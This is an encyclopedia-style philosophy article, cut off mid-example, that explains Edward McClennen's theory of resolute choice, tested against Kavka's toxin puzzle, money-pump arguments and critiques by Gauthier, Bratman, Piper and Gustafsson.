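# Edward McClennen's resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

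## The toxin puzzle and three ways of choosing over time

Resolute choice is the view that an agent who has adopted the best plan open to her can be rational in carrying it out, even when she would choose differently if deciding afresh. Edward McClennen defended it at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The view belongs to the theory of dynamic choice, which deals with decisions made in a series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the central problem is that a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each one looks sensible on its own. For example, someone wants to save for retirement but on each payday prefers one more small indulgence before starting to save.

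The hardest test of McClennen's view is a thought experiment published seven years before his book. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) described a person who can gain a fortune by intending to do something unpleasant, without ever having to do it.

### The billionaire's offer

An eccentric billionaire presents the agent with a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but would not endanger her life or have lasting effects. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she has every reason to trust, will check for the intention. If she passes, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning, hours before the time for drinking. She is then free to change her mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

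Kavka describes a series of failed attempts to get the money, which at first looks easy to win. The agent first plans to take the million and skip the toxin, but if that is still her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink. She then decides to intend tonight to drink it and change her mind in the morning. This also fails because a plan to change her mind is a plan not to drink, so at most she intends to form the intention.

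Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself a separate reason to drink. She could make a promise to someone who would never release her from it. She could sign away everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she hasn't drunk the toxin by tomorrow evening, or hire a hitman to enforce the plan. Any of these might work, but the billionaire's contract rules them all out, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to herself would help only if she were one of the rare people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, and Kavka stipulates that she is not. Nor can she convince herself that drinking secures the money, because either she is the first person to get the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

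The puzzle depends on the exclusions, because a hitman would give her an excellent reason to drink. With such arrangements ruled out, she has to decide to drink while knowing that, by the time she lifts the vial, nothing she does can affect the money.

### Why the intention will not form

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps. Whether the agent has the million by morning does not depend on what she does in the afternoon. So in the afternoon she will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will give her a substantial reason not to. She can see this tonight. A person cannot intend to do what she rightly believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do, so the agent cannot form the intention and does not get the money.

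A critic can challenge either the last premise, about what a person is able to intend, or the early step from "drinking will not affect the money" to "there will be no good reason to drink". That step assumes that good reasons for an act must lie in its consequences. Someone who thinks that an earlier plan can itself supply a reason will reject the step, and this is roughly McClennen's position.

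One of Kavka's two conclusions is that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. These reasons are features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If intentions were inner performances, or orders one gives oneself, the agent would only have to perform one at midnight to get the million. The million is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. Intentions are therefore "only partly volitional". Reasons for action limit what a person can intend, much as evidence limits what she can believe.

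Kavka also concludes that people judge intentions both by the consequences of having them and by whether the intended act is rational. These two tests usually agree, but in the toxin puzzle they conflict, so the agent must fail to act rationally, fail to intend rationally, or lose some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she need not drink to win. Kavka had already made a similar point about deterrence, where the intention is conditional (to retaliate if attacked), and the toxin case extends it to unconditional intentions. Philosophers now use the term "autonomous benefits" for benefits that come from forming an intention and do not depend on carrying it out.

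Most philosophers who have written on the puzzle agree that an ordinary rational agent could not win the million just by deciding to drink the toxin, but they disagree about why. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, argued that Kavka's claim about reasons is too strong. Suppose the agent slips the toxin into tomorrow's tea and arranges to forget having done so. She can then unknowingly intend to drink it, with no reason to drink toxin. That breaks the billionaire's rules, but it is still an intention without a reason for the act. Mele also invented Ted, whom an evil genius will cause to drink any non-fatal toxin within reach, whatever Ted decides. Ted reasons that since he is going to drink the toxin anyway, he might as well intend to and collect the money. On this account, the rest of us can't form the intention because we are convinced that when the time comes we will not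 even try to drink.

In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) accepts that Ted refutes Kavka's version and proposes a different obstacle. Rudy-Hiller argues that a person cannot intend an act if she believes she will have no motive that could explain her doing it on purpose. The motive need only explain the act, not justify it, and Rudy-Hiller thinks Ted has such a motive.

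The dispute over Ted bears directly on McClennen, though Ted is a very odd case and one may doubt how much he tells us about anybody else. If the obstacle is the agent's own forecast that she will not drink, then an agent with good grounds for the opposite forecast could win the money. Ted can rely on his evil genius for those grounds, and a person who reliably sticks to her plans could rely on her own character, supposing it can be rational to be such a person. Rudy-Hiller names McClennen and David Gauthier, a philosopher with a related theory of rational plans, as the most prominent dissenters from the view that the million cannot be won.

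### The puzzle as a decision tree

Decision theorists draw problems like this as trees. A choice node is a point at which the agent must choose, and a plan specifies, at the start, what she is to choose at every node she may reach. The toxin case has two choice nodes. At the midnight node, she either forms the intention to drink or does not. If she does not, the tree ends and she gets nothing. If she does, she gets the million and the tree continues to the afternoon node, where she either drinks the toxin or does not.

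Suppose the million is worth 100 to her and the day of illness is worth −10. Then being paid and not drinking is worth 100, being paid and drinking is worth 90, and going unpaid is worth 0.

To get 100, she must intend at midnight to drink and then not drink in the afternoon. If she foresees at midnight that she will not drink, the scanner finds no intention and she gets 0. If she correctly expects to drink, she gets 90. She gets 100 only if she expects to drink and turns out to be wrong, and nobody can plan to be wrong about herself in this way. An agent who accurately foresees what she will do can therefore get only 90 or 0.

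The outcome worth 90 depends on what she does in the afternoon, when drinking is the worse of her two options. Levy notes that McClennen called this a "coordination problem" within one person. The agent at midnight needs the cooperation of the agent the following afternoon, who by then has nothing to gain from cooperating.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

McClennen distinguished three ways of handling a tree of this kind. Two go back to the economist Robert Strotz, who in 1956 studied consumers who depart from their spending plans as their tastes change. McClennen added the third mainly for agents whose way of evaluating risky prospects does not fit standard expected utility theory, and who therefore risk abandoning their plans halfway. *Connections*, a late chapter of McClennen (1990), explains that the main argument concerns these agents. The definitions apply just as well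 to the toxin puzzle.

A myopic chooser picks whatever looks best at each node, without considering what she will choose later. (Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* also use the term "naive".) At midnight she treats every outcome in the tree as available and aims for the 100. But she plans to leave the vial alone, so she doesn't intend to drink, and she gets 0. She is like the agent at the start of Kavka's paper, who gleefully signs the contract.

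An even more thoughtless version of her might do better. Suppose she decides at midnight that drinking the toxin is worth a million dollars, without considering what she will prefer tomorrow. The scanner detects a real intention. In the afternoon she compares 100 with 90 and pours the toxin away. Kavka's agent cannot do the same because she has already worked out what she will prefer in the afternoon, and the contract forbids her to make herself forget it.

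A sophisticated chooser works by backward induction. She predicts what she would choose at the last node, then makes each earlier choice given that prediction. She counts a plan as available only if she predicts she will carry it out. In the toxin case, she starts with the afternoon, when she would not drink because 100 is better than 90. The plan of intending to drink and then drinking is therefore not available to her, and neither is the intention, so she gets 0. This is odd because she has made no mistake at either node, yet both at midnight and in the afternoon she would rather have had the 90.

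A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then acts on it, even where she would have chosen otherwise without it. In McClennen's phrase, which Lotito quotes, she treats her evaluation at the start as "dispositive of evaluation in the future". Nobody can knowingly adopt the plan that ends in 100, so she compares 90 with 0 and sincerely adopts the plan of drinking. The scanner detects her intention and the billionaire pays. In the afternoon she drinks and ends with 90, although she already has the money and could still get 100 by not drinking.

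McClennen also characterised the three choosers by the conditions on rational choice that each breaks. Dynamic consistency requires an agent's choices at later nodes to match the plan she adopted. The myopic chooser breaks this condition whenever she drops a plan midway. Separability requires an agent to choose at each node as she would if the tree had begun there, considering only the outcomes she can still reach. The resolute chooser breaks this second condition. She drinks the toxin if she had planned to, but would leave it alone if she were given the vial and a million dollars without having made a plan.

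The sophisticated chooser respects both conditions and gives up a third, which McClennen called normal-form/extensive-form coincidence. Under this condition, a plan should be worth the same to the agent whether she carries it out step by step or settles all of it with a single choice at the start, for example by setting a machine to do the rest. If a machine could administer the toxin tomorrow, and the billionaire accepted switching it on as a way of intending to drink, the sophisticated chooser would switch it on at once and get 90. Without the machine, she gets 0 from a plan with the same steps.

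### Ulysses, with and without the rope

The machine is a form of precommitment, which means removing or penalising an option in advance, usually at some sacrifice, so that one's later self keeps to the plan. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the Sirens. He would most like to hear them sing while he is unbound and then sail home to Ithaca. His second choice is to get home after an uncomfortable and humiliating time tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island for good. He knows that if he hears the song unbound, he will want to stay.

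A myopic Ulysses sails toward the Sirens unbound, fully intending to continue home, but never leaves their island. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that the song will seduce him, concludes that he can't sail past unbound, and orders the crew to tie him up, as he does in Homer. A resolute Ulysses would steer the ship himself and stay on course while hearing the song. Unlike the Ulysses who is tied up, he could still land, but he chooses not to.

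Precommitment can work by changing an agent's incentives without physically restraining her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice describes a workplace savings scheme that deducts part of each month's pay and charges a heavy penalty for withdrawals. The saver can still withdraw her money, but the penalty changes what she will want to do. The Pentagon son's suggestions are of this kind. Suppose the billionaire allowed them, and the agent paid 5 in legal fees for a contract that would ruin her if she failed to drink. Backward induction would now predict that she drinks, so she could sincerely intend to, and she would finish with 85. That is far better than 0, but 5 less than the resolute chooser gets without a contract. Kavka's terms forbid such contracts, which makes the toxin case an unusually clean test of whether resolve alone could win the money.

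Ulysses is a less clear example of resolute choice than he seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Decision Theory" denies that resolute choice applies to him, because the song changes his attitudes. Kavka's agent, both at midnight and in the afternoon, would most like to have the million without the illness. This difference from ordinary temptation matters to Richard Holton's account of resolutions. Sticking to the plan also gets Ulysses home unbound, as he wanted from the start, while Kavka's agent would be making herself ill for a day when the money is already in the bank.

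## McClennen's case for resolute choice

Kavka's puzzle takes up only a page or two near the end of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. McClennen's larger subject is whether the standard axioms of rational choice are justified. The first is the weak ordering principle, which he states in the opening chapter, *Introduction and sketch of the main argument*. It requires that an agent be able to compare any two options and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. McClennen adds that theorists usually assume, without saying so, that the ordering is context-free. The other axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers one prize to another also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, if the gambles are otherwise alike.

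Pragmatic arguments for these axioms are meant to show that people who violate them lose by their own standards. The best known is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He owns C and has $100. He pays a dollar to trade C for B, another to trade B for A, and a third to trade A for C, which leaves him with his old computer and $97. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory in this way.

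McClennen accepted the pragmatic standard and applied it to the axioms themselves. According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, he held that an axiom is a requirement of rationality only if violating it makes an agent pursue her objectives less effectively than she could have in the same circumstances. He argued that independence fails this test because a resolute agent can violate it without losing anything.

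### Three conditions and a lottery

McClennen's main opponent was the economist Peter Hammond. He had argued that anyone who violates either axiom will sometimes follow a plan that is worse, by her own preferences over outcomes, than another plan open to her. Lotito explains that McClennen rebuilt this argument from dynamic consistency, separability and normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, and showed that together they entail both axioms.

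McClennen wanted to drop the separability condition. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he points out that it demands more than choosing by consequences. If an agent has reversed her initial ranking of two outcomes, a rule to choose by her preferences over outcomes doesn't determine which ranking she should use. Separability requires the ranking she would use if the tree had begun at her current node.

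Suppose an agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. The gamble is worth about $2,426 on average, but she hates the thought of leaving with nothing. She also prefers a 0.33 chance of $2,500 to a 0.34 chance of $2,400, since she will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to such preferences in the 1950s, and many people share them.

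Her two preferences violate independence. A 0.34 chance of getting a 33/34 chance of $2,500 is a 0.33 chance of $2,500, because 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33. The second choice is therefore the first with the chance of winning in each option multiplied by 0.34. If u is utility and getting nothing has a utility of 0, her first preference means that u($2,400) is greater than 33/34 × u($2,500). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 shows that 0.34 × u($2,400) must be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500). Her second preference requires the reverse, so no assignment of utilities fits both.

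This becomes a problem of dynamic choice if a lottery comes before the first choice. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets for her. Sixty-six of them end the game with nothing. The other thirty-four bring her to a choice node, where she can take $2,400 or gamble on which of the thirty-four tickets was drawn. Thirty-three of them pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. Before the draw, planning to take the money gives her a 0.34 chance of $2,400, and planning to gamble gives her a 0.33 chance of $2,500. She prefers the plan to gamble. But if she reaches the node, she will face the first choice, in which she prefers the sure $2,400.

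The three conditions now conflict. Coincidence of normal and extensive form requires her to value the plan to gamble as she values the equivalent single gamble, and so to adopt it. Dynamic consistency then requires her to gamble at the node, but separability requires her to take the $2,400. She could satisfy all three only if her two preferences matched, as independence requires. If she keeps her preferences, she has to give up one of the conditions, and McClennen asks which one she can give up without ending up worse off.

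### What each chooser gets

The myopic chooser gives up dynamic consistency. She plans to gamble, reaches the node and takes the $2,400. A trader can exploit this. Suppose she starts out committed to taking the money. Before the draw she pays a dollar to switch to the gamble, and at the node she pays another dollar to switch back. She has spent two dollars to end up where she began. (If one of the sixty-six blank tickets comes up, she has wasted only one.)

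The sophisticated chooser foresees this. She knows that she would take the $2,400, so she rules out the plan to gamble and settles for a 0.34 chance of $2,400, which she likes less. If someone offers, for $5 in advance, to gamble on her behalf and ignore any later pleas, she will accept as long as she still prefers the 0.33 chance after paying the fee. Nobody can money-pump her, but she pays for a prospect that a single choice at the start would have given her free. She gives up the condition that normal and extensive form coincide.

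The resolute chooser adopts the plan to gamble and, if she reaches the node, gambles. She has her 0.33 chance of $2,500 and keeps her $5. She gives up separability, since she would have taken the $2,400 if someone had offered her the same choice without the urn.

If this is a rational way to choose, Hammond's argument no longer supports independence. The agent's unusual attitude to risk makes her worse off only when she combines it with myopic or sophisticated choice. The publisher's description of McClennen (1990) states the general result cautiously: the theory of rational choice is "less deterministic than many suppose".

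### The argument against separability

The case for resolute choice depends on whether a rational agent may ignore separability. McClennen considers several defences of separability. One, from the theory of action, is that whatever moves a person to act must be present when she acts, so her past preferences cannot move her now. McClennen replies that this does little to support separability, because she may now prefer to do what she earlier planned. Other defenders treat separability as a basic form of consistency, which requires a person to choose at a node as she would in the same position without the history. Some of them justify this requirement by appealing to intuition, but McClennen observes that after forty years of debate many people plainly have the opposite intuition.

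McClennen would find a pragmatic defence of separability more persuasive, but he thinks the pragmatic evidence counts against it. An agent who accepts separability either settles for less or pays someone to bind her. If she is bound, she also loses freedom, because others act for her, and flexibility, because she may need to untie herself in circumstances she did not foresee. Ulysses, for example, can do nothing if his crew mutinies while he is tied to the mast.

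Decision theorists tell the myopic chooser to become sophisticated because sophisticated choosers do better. They assume that once she understands her losses and sees that she can avoid them, she has sufficient reason to change. McClennen gives the sophisticated chooser the same argument for becoming resolute. Anyone who accepts the argument for sophistication but rejects it for resoluteness needs to explain why.

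Defenders of sophisticated choice maintain that resolute choice isn't really open to a rational agent. McClennen concedes that the argument from costs "goes nowhere" unless resolute choice is available. He also accepts that a resolute agent may drop her plan when she learns something new about the outcomes, and that an agent who doubts her own capacity for rational choice has a weaker case for being resolute. Within these limits, he concludes that weakness of will is a sign of imperfect rationality and that advice about precommitment is for people who are not fully rational.

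### The toxin with a binding for sale

Kavka's contract forbids every arrangement that would force the agent to drink. McClennen discusses a more permissive version, in which a sophisticated chooser may be able to buy such an arrangement and so form a real intention. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes one she might buy. Shortly before midnight, someone straps her to a couch and puts a tube in her mouth. The tube leads to the vial, and a timed lock will release the toxin at eight in the morning. If the billionaire accepts this as an intention to drink, becoming a millionaire is surely worth a bad night and a day's illness.

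The couch costs 5 and leaves the sophisticated agent with 85, as a contract with penalties would, while the resolute agent gets 90. Both are paid and both drink the toxin, so their payoffs differ only because of the fee and the night on the couch. Gauthier uses this comparison against anyone who thinks drinking is mad. Such a person would presumably agree that the couch is worth it, yet the agent who manages without it does strictly better.

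The comparison is persuasive about which agent has the better day. It does less to show that drinking is rational, because the resolute agent makes a choice in the morning and the agent on the couch does not. Gauthier has his objector similarly say that deciding to drink is sensible if she can do it, but that drinking is still irrational. McClennen needs to explain why the later self should drink.

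### What the later self gains

McClennen defends only a cooperative kind of resolute choice, though he admits that it can also take the form of an earlier self coercing a later one. He builds on an idea of the economist Menahem Yaari, who treated a person with shifting preferences as several selves playing a game. Such games often end in a result that every player likes less than one they could have reached by cooperating. McClennen's resolute agent rejects plans that leave her selves in this position. Lotito reports the corresponding condition from the 1990 book, that one can expect an agent to carry out a resolute plan when failing to be resolute would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off.

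Adrian Piper gives a worked example in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, a Kantian study of rational agency with a chapter on McClennen. Irene wants to diet but expects to give in, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. When she makes her plan, she values sticking to the diet unaided at 5, the wired jaw at 4 and giving up the diet at 1. When the temptation comes, she values giving up at 5, sticking to the diet unaided at 3 and the wired jaw at 1. If she can't trust herself, she will have her jaw wired, which gives the earlier Irene 4 and the later Irene 1. If she sticks to the diet unaided, they get 5 and 3. The later Irene would still rather eat, but she does better than she would with her jaw wired.

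Irene's gain depends on the dentist. Piper also describes Myron, who cannot bring himself to have his jaw wired. Myron escapes nothing by later keeping to his diet, so he lacks Irene's reason to keep to it.

The lottery case has the same weakness. When a binding is for sale, the sophisticated agent pays $5 for it, so the resolute agent reaches the node with the same gamble and $5 more, and is better off by her own preferences at that point. When none is for sale, the sophisticated agent takes the sure $2,400 at the node, because by then she prefers it to the gamble. Resoluteness then benefits the self who made the plan at the expense of the self who carries it out. McClennen's appeal to mutual gain therefore covers only some of the cases that his defence of risk-takers needs.

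The toxin case does not have this weakness. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, the agent prefers the 90 she gets by being resolute to the 0 or 85 she would get by being sophisticated. But in the afternoon she could get 100 by not drinking the toxin. To be moved by McClennen's argument, she has to compare her life with that of a different kind of chooser, when she could instead compare drinking with not drinking.

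### Preferring to drink

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) denies that the resolute agent drinks the toxin against her own preferences. On his account, a rational agent never acts against the preferences for actions that she has at the time, but these can differ from her preferences over outcomes considered separately from any plan. Considering only the outcomes, the agent in the toxin puzzle still prefers a healthy afternoon to a sick one. But because she is partway through a plan that has already brought her a million dollars, she prefers drinking the toxin to pouring it away.

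Her ranking thus varies with context, which the weak ordering principle, as usually understood, does not allow. McClennen knew that this would look suspicious. He cites work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on people who reverse their choices when the same options are worded differently, and he accepts that such reversals seem irrational. But he suggests that in some situations context-sensitive preferences are useful and therefore rational.

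McClennen wants to show that any agent can have a reason to treat her plans as binding. He finds that reason in what she gains by being able to coordinate with herself. Because she understands these gains, she behaves as if she valued carrying out her plans. He could have argued more easily by assuming that she simply likes keeping to her plans, since drinking the toxin would then satisfy a present taste and would not be puzzling. He rejects this assumption as ad hoc because it would cover only people who happen to have that taste.

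MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks a deeper change is necessary. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. MacIntosh's rational agent comes to care more about keeping her promise than about getting a shorter sentence. In the toxin puzzle, she would have to acquire a new aim that drinking the toxin fulfils. MacIntosh worries, in response to Gauthier, that an agent whose desires stay the same will still prefer to break her commitment once it has had its effect. McClennen's agent keeps her old desires, so the worry applies to her too.

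### Gauthier's test

Gauthier also concludes that the agent should drink, but he evaluates commitments a little differently. He begins with an example adapted from Hume, in which one farmer's crops ripen next week and another's ripen in a fortnight. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing from returning the favour. Both know this, so each harvests alone. They could have cooperated if the first farmer had been able to sincerely assure the second that he would help in return, but to do that he must expect to have good reason to keep his word.

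Gauthier holds that it is rational to make a commitment and keep it if one expects to do better by making and keeping it than by making none. While the commitment stands, the agent deliberates only among actions compatible with it. A farmer who gets help with his harvest and returns it does better than one who harvests alone, so he should return the help. In the toxin case, the agent compares a payoff of 90 from making and keeping the commitment with 0 from making none, and drinks. Gauthier says it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

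This test is stricter than one he had defended in 1984, under which an agent should carry out any intention that it was, on balance, to her advantage to form. Sincere threats, including threats of nuclear retaliation, passed the old test but normally fail the new one. Suppose a farmer threatens to let a shared lane decay unless his neighbour keeps helping to maintain it, and the neighbour stops anyway. If the farmer carries out the threat, he ends up worse off than if he had never made it. McClennen's demand that both selves gain seems to exclude such threats as well, since the self who must carry one out gains nothing.

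Unexpectedly, the agent in the lottery should take the $2,400 under Gauthier's test rather than gamble as planned. The plan does not improve her chance of reaching the node, and without it she would have taken the money there, so gambling leaves her with something she likes less. Gauthier noticed a related problem with assurances. If exchanging help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5, an unconditional assurance has an expected value of 6.4, so he would like to give one. But under the test he is not bound by it if he is unlucky, and the neighbour can work this out and refuses to help. Gauthier's remedy is to evaluate whole policies, so that the farmer compares his position with what he could have expected without such a policy. This might also justify the gambler's plan if she faces enough such lotteries. The toxin case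 avoids these problems because it involves no luck.

McClennen regarded his argument as parallel to Gauthier's and treated the differences as minor for most purposes. But he objected to Gauthier's term "constrained maximizer" because he held that the resolute agent does what she most prefers at the time, without constraint. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises the two solutions together.

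### Resoluteness without the reward

For both McClennen and Gauthier, a plan's authority comes from what the agent gains by being able to follow it. Piper thinks McClennen's theory supports a stronger claim. In Piper's example, Phoebe resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital. When the day comes, paying for a limousine would cost her less overall, though nothing has changed since she resolved to drive him. Piper argues that Phoebe still has a reason to drive him, because acting on her earlier resolve preserves a unified and internally consistent self.

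Piper supports this with another dieter, Dennis. At first he prefers dieting freely to having his jaw wired, then he prefers the wired jaw to breaking his diet, and finally he prefers breaking his diet to dieting freely. Together these preferences form a cycle, like Alex's over computers. For Piper, resolute choice keeps a person's preferences transitive over time, and this makes it a law of reason in Kant's sense, whether or not it benefits the person. Keeping promises to other people is then one application of the same law.

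McClennen resisted any such step. In a note that Piper quotes from the 1990 book, he mentions a possible "deontic" theory of resolute choice, in which resolving to do something would be enough to bind the agent, much as promising is in some moral theories, but he did not want to detach resoluteness from its pragmatic basis. Piper replies that McClennen would be right to call a liking for consistency ad hoc, but that the argument does not rest on one, because a person must already be a unified self before she can like or dislike anything.

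Even if that is true, it is unclear how much it requires of Phoebe. People change their minds about lifts to the hospital without ceasing to be unified selves. A sophisticated chooser can also claim to be consistent over time, since she never adopts a plan she expects to drop. McClennen's version at least gives her a reason in terms she already accepts, since she got 0 when she could have had 90.

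## The case for sophisticated choice against McClennen

By the afternoon, the agent in the toxin puzzle either has the million or doesn't, and drinking the toxin can't change that. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), the philosopher of action Michael Bratman builds the strongest argument against resolute choice on this fact. He allows that she can rank whole courses of action, including ones that began last night. But she controls only what happens from now on, and Bratman holds that a rational agent decides by ranking the options she still controls. She can either drink the toxin, which would make her ill for a day and bring her no benefit, or leave it and stay well.

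An agent who reasons this way never gets the money and ends with 0, while the resolute chooser ends with 90. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is compelling only at midnight, when the agent gets 0 if she adopts no plan and 90 is clearly better. By the afternoon, 0 is no longer a possible outcome, because abandoning the plan now gets her 100. Her reason for adopting the plan is therefore not a reason for finishing it.

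Bratman does give plans some weight. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he points out that reconsidering a plan takes time and can upset other plans built around it. Someone who has decided on the theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected may reasonably go in without reopening the question, even if she would have chosen the piano concert had she started from scratch. People mostly do this out of habit, and the habit is reasonable if it serves them well in the long run. But the toxin agent saves herself a day of pain with a moment's thought, so the trouble of reconsidering can't explain why she should drink.

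On Bratman's reading, McClennen extends the same two-level reasoning to cases where the agent has stopped to think and can see that departing from the plan would be better. Bratman compares this to the "rule-worship" that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart criticized in some utilitarians, who would follow a generally useful rule even when they could see that breaking it would do more good.

### Six readings of resoluteness

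Gustafsson's objections come from a defence of money-pump arguments, and they start from a pump that works even on people who look ahead. Alex owns computer A, and he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader will make him up to three offers and leave as soon as he accepts one. The first is to keep A and pay a dollar, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C.

Alex reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept the third offer, since he prefers C to A. Refusing the second would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B, so he would accept the second. Refusing the first would then leave him with B. He would rather have A and a dollar less than have B, so he accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for a computer he already owns. A resolute Alex would refuse all three offers and keep A without paying.

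Gustafsson argues that this escape stops looking plausible once someone spells out what being resolute involves, and finds six accounts of it in the literature. On the counter-preferential reading, Alex turns down C while preferring, all things considered, to take it. Gustafsson calls this irrational, and McClennen denied that a resolute agent acts against the preferences she has when she acts. On the constraint reading, adopting the plan leaves Alex unable to depart from it. That seems false of Alex, who can still say yes to the trader, and it is false of Kavka's agent, who by stipulation is free to change her mind.

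Gustafsson cites McClennen for three of the remaining readings.

### Revising one's preferences

On the revision reading, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that she wants to carry it out at every later node. Alex comes to prefer A to both B and C, so he no longer wants to accept the trader's offers.

Gustafsson replies that this concedes the money-pump argument. The argument was supposed to show that Alex's circular preferences are irrational, and it succeeds if he has to replace them to keep his dollar. This objection doesn't apply to the toxin puzzle. Nobody thinks it's irrational for Kavka's agent to want the million without the illness, and the fact that she could profit from changing her preferences doesn't make them irrational.

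Another of Gustafsson's objections carries over better. Refusing an offer is different from refusing it while also changing one's preferences. If Alex can do the second, the tree should show it as a separate option, and that option may have a drawback. If the drawback is large enough, he would rather pay the trader.

We can do the same with the toxin puzzle by giving her the option, at midnight, of coming to prefer drinking. If this change doesn't reduce her payoff, she chooses it and ends with 90, measured by her original preferences. If it reduces her payoff by 5, she ends with 85, as she would on Gauthier's couch. If the reduction is more than 90, she declines. Backward induction leads to these same choices. When she takes the option, she predicts that she will drink because by then she will want to, so she is a sophisticated chooser with an unusual ability to change her preferences.

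McClennen could reply that the agent's preference for drinking comes from understanding what the plan has gained her, and isn't a separate change she makes to herself. This is closer to what he says, but in the afternoon she understands equally well that she can have 100 by not drinking.

### Caring about the plan

On the second-order reading, the agent keeps her ordinary preferences and also has a preference for steadfastness, which moves her to keep to her plans. Gustafsson objects that this addition is redundant, because the axioms of expected utility apply to her overall preferences, which should already include anything she cares about, including steadfastness.

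This objection applies unchanged to the toxin puzzle. If the agent values keeping to her plan at 11, drinking is worth 101 to her and pouring the toxin away is worth 100. She drinks, but so would a sophisticated chooser with the same tastes. As Rudy-Hiller notes, Kavka's stipulation about promises to oneself also excludes such an agent. McClennen also did not want to rely on a mere taste for constancy.

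The fine-grained reading treats the history as part of the outcomes. Alex's last choice is then between keeping A as planned and taking C in breach of his plan. He can prefer to keep A as planned while still preferring C to A considered just as computers. Gustafsson asks why Alex should care about the plan, since whatever reasons he had for adopting it no longer apply, and the bare fact that he once adopted it is not a reason to follow it. Even when he made the plan, Alex did not want to choose A over C at the end.

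The toxin agent is in the same position. Even at midnight, her only reason for planning to drink is that she can't get paid otherwise, and by the afternoon she has already been paid.

Alex might also refuse to pay because he hates being money-pumped, and Gustafsson answers this with an argument about sunk costs. Once Alex can no longer keep A for nothing, that loss is in the past and shouldn't affect what he does next. The argument fits the toxin puzzle less neatly, because there the agent has a past gain instead of a past loss. But the gain is just as fixed, and drinking the toxin does nothing to protect it.

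Some preferences that depend on the past do seem reasonable. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Once the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. A comparable difference is hard to find in the toxin puzzle. Pouring the toxin away cheats nobody, since the billionaire agreed to pay for the intention alone.

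### Following the plan unless one prefers not to

Gustafsson attributes the last reading to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. On this conservative reading, an agent keeps to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it.

The conservative rule matters for agents who can't rank their options. Suppose someone has no preference between two very different jobs. She turns down the second to keep the first, then hears that the second is available again at slightly lower pay. She may also have no preference between the first job and this worse version of the second. If she takes it, she ends up with a worse version of the job she turned down. Under the rule, she must keep the first job. Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires this, because she doesn't prefer the first job to the worse version of the second.

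The rule does not lead the agent to drink the toxin, whatever its merits in other cases. In the afternoon she prefers not to drink, so the rule lets her abandon the plan, and she does no better than the sophisticated chooser. To get the million, she needs a stronger form of resoluteness, but Gustafsson finds the stronger forms either irrational or no different from having other preferences.

### The dispute over separability

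Gustafsson says that the reasons for adopting a plan are no longer relevant once the agent reaches a later node. This is close to restating separability, and McClennen can fairly answer that he has been asking for a defence of that condition. Gustafsson also admits that ruling out certain preferences as irrational departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would treat a preference for keeping to plans as given.

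Calling the resolute plan unavailable does not settle the matter either. Verbeek points out in *Justifying Rational Choice* that the sophisticated chooser rules out the plan because she expects to abandon it, and that she expects this because she will treat the later choice as if she faced it for the first time. Without that commitment to separability, the plan becomes available again.

Verbeek gives an example in which separability looks wrong. A woman chooses among three lotteries and knows nothing about how likely each event is. She wants to keep her largest possible regret small, where regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got given the same event.

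| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret among all three | Largest regret between X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Y | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | not included |
| Z | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

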